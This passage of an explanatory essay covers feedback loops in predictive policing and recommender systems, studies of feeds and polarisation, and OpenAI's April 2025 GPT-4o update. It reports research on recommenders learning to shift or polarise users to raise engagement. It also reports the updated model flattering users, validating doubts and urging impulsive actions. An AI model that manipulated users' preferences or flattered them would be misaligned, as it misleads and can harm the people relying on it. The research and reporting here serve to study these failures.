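These results support the 2016 claim that an early burst of popularity can have lasting effects, but they don't establish that the loop gain was above 1. Inequality levelled off in each experiment, and a gain of about 1 would also preserve early luck. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets because those have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

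### Predictive policing as an urn

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, and many of those records come from patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), which appeared after the 2016 warning but concerns software that was already in use. Their main example is PredPol, which they say the Los Angeles police and other cities were using at the time.

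Ensign and colleagues model this with a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine one police officer, two districts, A and B, and an urn with a ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day:

1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gets another ball of the same colour.

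If the urn holds $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, and a patrol in district A finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is

$$\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}\,\lambda_A.$$

The first factor is how often the officer goes to A, and the second is how often there is crime to find there. An accurate record of crime would depend only on the second.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the urn's long-run share of red balls is random, with an average equal to the starting share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With a large record at the start, the result stays close to the starting share. Two districts of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past incidents on record. An urn that started with those numbers would settle near 62% for the first district even if crime were equal in both. Because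 the gain is 1, the urn preserves the original imbalance without enlarging it, and further patrolling does not reveal that the districts have equal crime.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, with probability 1. They assume that police should divide their time in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52%. A department that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible might not mind that result, but its records would still falsely suggest that nearly all crime happened in B.

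One colour can take a very long time to dominate this urn, because the number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. If the two colours start level, the number of red balls has to grow about a thousandfold before black is twice as common. Larger differences between districts speed this up, and so does discarding old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts for 1,000 days, using estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates and giving each old record a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. The urn came to send all patrols to the busier district, although that district's fair share was 56.7%.

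Police also learn about crime from residents' calls, which don't depend on where the officer went. Suppose both districts have equal crime, residents' reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, and reports arrive from both districts every day. On average, only one in three new records then depends on the patrol, so a 10-point lead in patrols produces a lead of about 3.3 points in new records. Because the gain is only about a third, an accidental lead fades. A real difference between districts still gets larger, and for the two Oakland districts, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

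That distortion is fairly mild, but PredPol did worse in simulation. Ensign and colleagues ran its prediction method on the Oakland data 300 times, simulating a year each time and retraining it daily on the previous 180 days. Its allocation of patrols varied wildly between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from measurements of patrols in a real city. Some of the assumptions favor the software. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate in every district and that patrols don't change how much they report, although they cite evidence that real reporting is uneven. If people report more crime when they see more police, their reports become part of the loop too.

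## How recommenders learn from the clicks they cause

A recommender on a video or shopping site scores the available items for each user, shows the few with the highest scores, and records what the user clicks or how long they watch. The developers then retrain it on those records, and the cycle repeats. The patrol urn collected crime records in much the same way, but the amount of crime in that model was fixed, while a recommender's users can change.

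Many recommenders score items by matrix factorisation. The model gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers so that items people chose get high scores.

The order of the list also affects what people choose. The simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) use a formula that approximates real click rates. Under it, the tenth item has to appeal to a user about six times as much as the first to be clicked instead.

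### The exposure loop and the taste loop

This cycle can contain two loops. In the exposure loop, the recommender gets no data about items it doesn't show, so a mistakenly low score can last, like the underestimate in the Bing example. This can happen even if nobody's tastes change.

In the taste loop, what people see changes what they want. Someone who gets cooking videos every evening may come to like them. Their clicks then accurately reflect a taste that the site helped to create.

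Showing some users a random selection would correct the errors of the exposure loop, because that loop doesn't change what users like. It would measure the results of the taste loop but not correct them.

Chaney and colleagues isolated the exposure loop in simulations by keeping every user's tastes fixed. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Users picked one item per step, based on its place in the list and a fairly accurate idea of how much they would enjoy it. The recommenders ranked items by popularity, attributes, friends' choices or matrix factorisation. For comparison, one recommender ranked items at random and an "ideal" one ranked them by each user's true tastes.

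To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the fraction of items chosen by either that both had chosen. Similar people should choose similar things, so the researchers counted only the overlap beyond what an ideal recommender produced.

Recommenders trained only once made users' choices slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, but the difference soon disappeared. When retrained at every step, every recommender except the random one made choices more alike than the ideal did, and this difference kept growing without a matching gain in how much users got out of their choices. The users who lost most compared with the ideal were generally those whose choices had become most alike.

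The size of the effect is hard to judge because Chaney and colleagues report these results only in charts. They also give the length of a run as 1,000 steps in one place and 100 in another. The comparison is uneven too, because the recommenders they trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, while the retrained ones started with ten. Some of the difference may come from starting with less data, but that would not easily explain why the excess kept growing.

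In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) started with real ratings from the film site MovieLens. They trained a matrix factorisation model, recommended films to simulated users, added the results to the data and retrained. They measured variety as the average distance between films, based on 1,128 descriptive tags such as "futuristic". In one run, this distance fell from 6.75 before the recommender started to 6.30 by the tenth round. The drop was small, about 7%, but far larger than chance would produce.

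The simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave exactly the rating the model had predicted. The model was therefore learning from its own predictions, and no user could correct a mistake. This setup is closer to a worst case than to a typical film site.

### When interest itself can run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model the taste loop. They write $\mu_t(a)$ for a user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$, with positive numbers for interest and negative ones for dislike. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

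$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert=\infty,$$

which means that it eventually gets further from its starting point than any limit one cares to name, though it may come back. It is strongly degenerate if the ordinary limit is infinite, so that interest leaves and does not return.

Jiang and colleagues prove that either kind can follow from fairly mild conditions if the site keeps showing the same item:

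- **Weak degeneracy:** above some level, interest always has some chance of rising, and below that level it always has some chance of falling.
- **Strong degeneracy:** in addition, single steps have a maximum size. When interest is very high, it rises on average by at least a fixed amount per step, and when it is very low, it falls by at least that amount.

Only strong degeneracy resembles a self-reinforcing loop, because the weak conditions can be met without any reinforcement. For example, a user whose interest moves up or down by one point on each toss of a fair coin meets them, since a random walk eventually passes every limit.

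In the simplest version of the model,

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b.$$

This is the recurrence for the ad that deserved its lead, with a loop gain of $1+k$. The gain is above 1 when $k$ is above 0, so interest can then grow without limit.

For their simulation, Jiang and colleagues assume that a user with interest $\mu$ in an item clicks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click raises interest by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same step. At an interest of 0, the user clicks half the time and the two effects cancel out on average. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise further. With a step of 0.01, the largest in the simulation, the gain near 0 is about 1.005 per showing, so a small interest doubles, on average, after about 140 showings.

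Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item in this simulation runs to an extreme, which does not seem right. They drew the steps at random between −0.01 and 0.01. If an item's step is negative, a click lowers interest in it and makes the next click less likely, so interest stays around neutral.

### Why an accurate model can make things worse

Jiang and colleagues then compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. An "oracle" was given the user's exact interest in each item and showed the top five. An "optimal oracle" was given the rate at which the user's interest in each item would grow and showed the five with the highest rates. Two bandit algorithms learned from clicks, and the last recommender picked at random. The optimal oracle moved the user's interests fastest, followed by the oracle, the bandits and the random recommender.

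The oracle's perfect accuracy speeds up the loop. It shows the items the user is most likely to click, and the clicks raise interest in those items, which keeps them at the top. If five items get all the showings, each appears 5,000 times, enough to move interest by up to 50 points. With random selection, each item appears about 250 times, enough for 2.5 points. At an interest of 5, the user already clicks more than 99% of the time, so most of the 50 points would have almost no effect on clicks. A less accurate model sometimes shows other items, which spreads the showings out.

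Adding a little random noise to the oracle's scores made the user's interests change faster, but adding more slowed the change. The oracle tended to keep recommending items that the user happened to like at the start, and a little noise helped it find items in which the user's interest would grow more quickly.

Adding new items can also prevent degeneration. If the pool is fixed, the site has to show some item infinitely often, so even random recommendations eventually cause degeneration. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the site can limit how often it shows any one item. In the simulations, this much growth stopped the degeneration under both bandits and the random recommender, but not under either oracle, which kept choosing the items with the strongest pull.

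Jiang and colleagues say that an "item" in their model can also be a category, which weakens the case for a growing pool of items as a remedy. A video site gets new videos constantly but new subjects much less often. If people become attached to subjects, new videos on the same subjects may not help much.

### When training rewards a change in the user

The oracle recommender changes its user as a side effect of showing what the user already likes. Training could also favour a recommendation because of how it changes the user.

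Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those who are hard to predict. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake.

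Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, and hidden if the learner still wouldn't learn that behaviour. Training only on immediate rewards can hide an incentive to change users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger's team showed that changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues tested agents that could cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by half a point in that round but raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agents only on the current round's reward, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often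 learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still used only the current round's reward, but the copying favoured agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

Researchers trained simulated news recommenders and selected the ones that predicted clicks most accurately. With selection, accuracy improved faster, and the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

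A company also selects in this way when it tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the most successful one. The months-long tests Bottou and colleagues describe could therefore favour a version that gradually makes its users easier to please.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders directly on long-term engagement. Their simulated users choose more consistently when they have certain preferences, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The users start with other preferences but can drift towards those. The table gives the engagement each recommender achieved, and the value of the same choices under the users' initial preferences and under those they would have developed with random recommendations.

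| Recommender optimises | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its recommendations had about zero value by the users' original standards. The version with the penalty does much better on the last two columns, as expected, since Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise the sum of all three.

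Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a recommender may learn to change its users even when it gains little by doing so. Their simulated recommender picked 30 articles per user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. With left-wing users, the trained recommender first tried left-wing and centrist articles, then showed mostly right-wing ones, which those users rarely clicked, and finally switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. A simpler strategy, which picked the first ten articles at random and then stayed with the most successful source, earned a similar reward, but training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy.

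### How far the premises hold

The argument that recommenders have an incentive to change their users applies only if training credits a recommendation for what the same user does later. Recommenders have traditionally been optimised for the user's current choice, which gives them no such incentive. By 2022, however, Carroll and colleagues described optimising long-term engagement, usually through reinforcement learning, as a growing trend, and cited work by YouTube and Meta. Some companies were therefore using the kind of training that could reveal the incentive, though this doesn't show that their systems had learned to act on it.

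The length of the horizon matters too, because if the reward covers a single session, training can't credit a recommendation for a change in taste that takes months. For training to favor such changes, the recommender would need to affect later sessions and get credit for them, or the company would have to choose between versions by their longer-term results. Changing the user's tastes must also earn more reward than serving their present ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where it would, and that real settings may differ.

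A recommender can shift people's tastes and learn from the result without any incentive to change them. This loop arises even with Jiang and colleagues' oracle, which considers only present interest. Carroll and colleagues' short-term recommender also shifted preferences, though less than their long-term one. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them.

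All of these results depend on assumptions about people. Krueger and colleagues call their model of users "extremely crude". The thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation, and it says it is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

The simulations also make contradictory assumptions about how recommendations change people's interests. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing people an article always makes them more interested in articles of that kind. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the effect depends on whether they click. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that articles from the opposing side strengthen people's existing views. So if a site showed right-wing articles to a left-wing reader, the reader would become more interested in right-wing articles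 in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, but more attached to left-wing ones in Kasirzadeh and Evans's.

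## Whether recommenders narrow what people see and think

Unlike these simulations, in which researchers set how easily users could be influenced, studies of real platforms involve actual people. Most of these studies concern politics, and many test the popular claim that sites such as YouTube and Facebook confine people to one-sided feeds and push them towards extreme views.

The claim that recommenders narrow what people see and think mixes several ideas. A filter bubble forms when a site that ranks items by predicted engagement mostly shows people more of what they already chose. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own opinions from one another. People can build one without an algorithm by choosing whom to follow. On a radicalisation path, often called a "rabbit hole", the recommendations get more extreme as a person keeps watching. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble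 recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests filter bubbles and rabbit holes in separate experiments, and defines radicalisation as a shift towards the extremes of opinion on a particular political issue.

A recommender creates a self-reinforcing loop only if its feed narrows what people see, the narrower feed changes what they think or want, and that change narrows the next feed by more than the original amount. Even strong evidence about what feeds show people therefore can't establish a loop without an effect on opinions.

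### What ranked feeds show people

Researchers often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Twitter in a preregistered audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They found that Twitter's engagement ranking gave more prominence to emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) used a browser extension to compare users' timelines with the accounts they had subscribed to. They also found that Twitter favored emotional and toxic tweets, and that it gave extra prominence to friends from the user's own community. Of these results, the extra prominence for friends is the closest to a filter bubble.

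The most detailed comparison dates from the summer of 2023, by which time Twitter had become X under Elon Musk's ownership. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in each of X's two feeds. The table gives the share of posts of each kind.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
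|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

X's algorithm clearly changed what people saw, mostly by replacing news with entertainment and activism. It is less clear whether it narrowed what they saw. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so the algorithm showed them more of the other side than their own choice of accounts did. But it also showed both Democrats and everyone else more activists from their own side, which fits the idea of a filter bubble better. On TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that bots' feeds leaned Republican. A lean towards one party could matter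 a great deal, but it differs from a filter bubble, in which each user gets more of what they already prefer.

Most of the worry about rabbit holes concerns YouTube. Many early audits started from a chosen video, followed the recommendations and measured how often they led to problematic content. *Systematic review*, a survey of this research, points out that most of these audits ignored users' own histories, so they reveal little about what YouTube would recommend to a particular person. Later audits did more to account for these histories. Liu and colleagues describe one that used 100,000 automated accounts to imitate users and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. It also found that extremity increased only slightly from one recommendation to the next.

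Another approach is to record what a panel of real people watch. According to the summary of these panels in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), people's viewing of radical videos did not increase on average over many months or during a long session, but it correlated strongly with what they looked at on other sites. In one such panel, described by Liu and colleagues, people often reached political videos through links elsewhere on the web rather than through YouTube's recommendations. But researchers can't tell from a panel what the same people would have watched without a recommender.

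Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to make that comparison. They picked 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and the rest included varying amounts of far-right material. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the videos that the real user had gone on to watch. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One played the top video in the sidebar, another played a random video from the sidebar, and the third played a random video from the homepage.

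The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. It did not change over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that the recommendations drifted toward the extremes. The far-right group made up only 1.12% of the histories in the panel.

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to adjust when the bots had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. A user who lost interest in far-right videos could therefore have left them behind fairly easily.

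The design treats whatever the real user watched as the user's own preference. This is an important gap, because if earlier recommendations had created that preference, the comparison would not count it as an effect of the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%, so the results don't apply to earlier years. The bots also covered several months of viewing in two or three days, and the panel included no phones.

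There is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see. The evidence that it restricts each person to their own side is mixed, and for YouTube since 2019 it mostly suggests that it does not.

### Whether the feed changes opinions

Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. In the "slanted" version, three of the four took the same side as the video the participant had just watched, and in the "balanced" version, two did. People watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions about their political attitudes a week before and immediately afterwards.

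The slanted version changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, it raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), opinions shifted detectably in only two groups, both in the same study of the minimum wage, by 0.03 and 0.05. The studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have found a large effect if there had been one.

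A fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole theory by showing people fixed sequences of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation made no difference to opinions. Moderates' opinions did vary with whether the videos were liberal or conservative, which suggests that the experiment could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people across the four experiments but excluded about 1,800 for taking part twice or not engaging with the videos.

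During the 2020 US election, academics ran a large field test on Facebook and Instagram with the sites' owner, Meta. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the sites and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports similar results from two related experiments that reduced users' exposure to like-minded sources and to reshared posts.

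Gauthier and colleagues got a different result on X. They randomly assigned users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on current issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents accounted for most of it.

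Users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not shift back. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other.

A different kind of ranking did change affective polarisation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked people to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to keep their normal feeds or see one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and down if they contained insults or outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

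Across all five alternatives, the gap in warmth between the parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of that rise. Stray and colleagues compare it with a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), which moved hostile partisan posts down the feed and reduced the gap by 2.1 points.

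The effect is small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' full index, and only two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects individually. Stray and colleagues found no change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the sites. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones, so changing every feed might have a larger effect.

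These experiments are good evidence that a site could slightly reduce partisan feeling by ranking posts differently. They don't show that engagement ranking had increased it by the same amount, because some of the alternatives added material that users would never have seen in an ordinary feed.

The evidence that feeds change political attitudes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change what people see. Feeds have some effect on attitudes, but it is small and depends on the platform, the question and the kind of change.

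### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current news but none on party loyalty. In the University of St.Gallen's summary of the experiment, the researchers suggest that political identity may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted. According to Stray and colleagues, Milli's team found that the political tweets Twitter recommended made users angry or sad. These reactions may well leave users' party loyalties and policy views unchanged.

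Switching an algorithm off also doesn't reliably show what effect switching it on had. In the X experiment, people who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. People who moved to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues think this could explain why the experiment at Meta found no effect, since it removed the algorithm from people who had already used it for a long time. They note that leaving Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

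The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of participants had been on the chronological feed, which they had to choose because the algorithm was the default. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who seek out a chronological feed might differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control.

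People's own choices also account for much of what they see. Even with balanced recommendations, Liu and colleagues' participants picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by choosing at random. Liu and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which like-minded sources provided a large share of what users saw, and personalised ranking accounted for some but not most of that share. They also cite evidence that viewers of extremist YouTube channels tend to subscribe to them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe research in which users of the right-wing site Parler found similar conspiratorial material elsewhere after it shut down. A feed can do less to narrow what people see if they have already narrowed it themselves, and changing the feed has less effect if they can find the same material elsewhere.

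Recommenders may still be partly responsible, since some of those choices began as recommendations. A user decides to subscribe to a channel, but an algorithm may have introduced them to it. Neither a panel nor a short experiment can easily separate the user's choice from the algorithm's influence.

### Whether changed users get a narrower feed

Researchers have hardly measured the last part of the claim, that people whose views or habits have changed then get a feed that changes them further.

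The best evidence again comes from X. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the users who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%, for users who had switched. A chronological feed shows only accounts that the user follows, so the difference came from changes in whom users chose to follow, and the algorithm affected what they saw even when they later turned it off.

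That is most of one cycle of the feedback loop, from the feed to the user and back to the feed. It isn't enough to estimate the loop's gain, because nobody measured whether the new accounts led people to follow more accounts of the same kind. The data also come from a few hundred users, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) proposes a loop that runs the opposite way from a filter bubble. X's feed shows Democrats many posts that conflict with their values, and some of them reply to argue. The algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts, which gives them more to argue with. This loop wouldn't need anyone's opinions to change, only their behaviour. The data are consistent with this account, but the researchers say that future work still has to test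 whether the link is causal.

Stray and colleagues mention related experiments in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising posts. If more polarised users like and share more polarising posts, they could make other people's feeds more polarising. Opinions would in turn affect feeds, but the size of this effect is unknown.

A well-run experiment could easily miss a slow loop. Suppose a change in the feed moves a user's opinion by 0.002 on Liu and colleagues' scale, and the loop multiplies that shift by 1.02 every week. The shift would be 0.0023 after seven weeks. After three years it would be about 0.044, which their studies could have detected. If the weekly factor were 0.98 instead, the shift would be 0.0017 after seven weeks and close to zero after three years. A seven-week experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.0006 to tell a growing shift from a shrinking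 one. After six months the difference would still be only about 0.002. Liu and colleagues suspect that they were already close to the limit of how many people researchers can recruit for studies this time-consuming.

Stray and colleagues say their six-month experiment probably captured the full effect, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Three months may well be long enough for habits such as daily time on a site to settle, but it seems less certain to be enough for political feelings, which have changed slowly over decades.

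But it is hard to attribute large effects to a loop that is too slow for any experiment to detect. The panels followed people for many months, and their average viewing of radical videos did not rise. The average could hide a small group whose viewing did rise, and Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't rule out such a group. Affective polarisation also began rising long before most feeds used algorithms (Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016), so recommenders can't explain most of the rise.

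None of these experiments, however long they lasted, could detect a loop that runs through the people who make the posts. Journalists, politicians and video makers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards, and their new posts reach everyone. If an experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, creators have no reason to notice, and both groups still see posts that the old ranking encouraged. Bottou and colleagues had much the same problem with Bing's advertisers, who took part in auctions in both groups of a test. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking, and think this could matter more than the effects they measured. To test this, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, and for the people who write for them.

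## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The experiments on social media changed the feeds of a few thousand people at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, for everyone, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. OpenAI called this sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. The company first explained the withdrawal on 29 April in a short post, "Sycophancy in GPT‑4o", which said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It gave a longer explanation on 2 May in "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy".

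### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an improvement in "both intelligence and personality", and that users started complaining right away.

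By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to follow later that day.

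When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Another user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Users were baiting the model by then, so these replies are poor evidence of how it treated ordinary questions. OpenAI gave no figure in its two posts for how much more sycophantic the updated model was.

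OpenAI says the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could be dangerous for someone relying on it for personal advice.

### The stated cause

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single update. It says the April 2025 update included changes to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations). One of these changes was a new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

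OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

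Changes that each look safe alone can easily do this together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 2 points more than a flattering one, and that each of two changes cuts this lead by 1.2 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.4. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is 1, the candid answer is 7.4 times as likely as the flattering one after training without the changes, and 2.2 times as likely with one change. With both changes, the flattering answer is 1.5 times as likely as the candid one. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found a slightly less candid model and perhaps not worried.

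Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler and more confident explanation than OpenAI did. They write that several teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's posts also differ on whether using the ratings in training was new. In April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, and said this update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it called the ratings an additional reward signal that the update had introduced. This surprised the programmer Simon Willison, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings another way, such as to choose training examples, and only made them a separate reward in April. OpenAI hasn't explained this in either post.

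OpenAI had trained on another kind of user reaction, if the Wall Street Journal's reporting is right. In December 2025 the newspaper described a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization" (reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. People who worked on the model said engineers kept using these preferences for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

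### Why the review didn't stop it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran a new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and this model's results generally looked good, including on behaviour. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to cause. Its written guidelines required models to avoid sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

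OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had already narrowed many candidates to a handful. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some people who tested HH by talking to it had doubts, but accounts of those doubts differ. OpenAI says that a few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing because some were more concerned about its tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning before launch. Either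 way, it released the model because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

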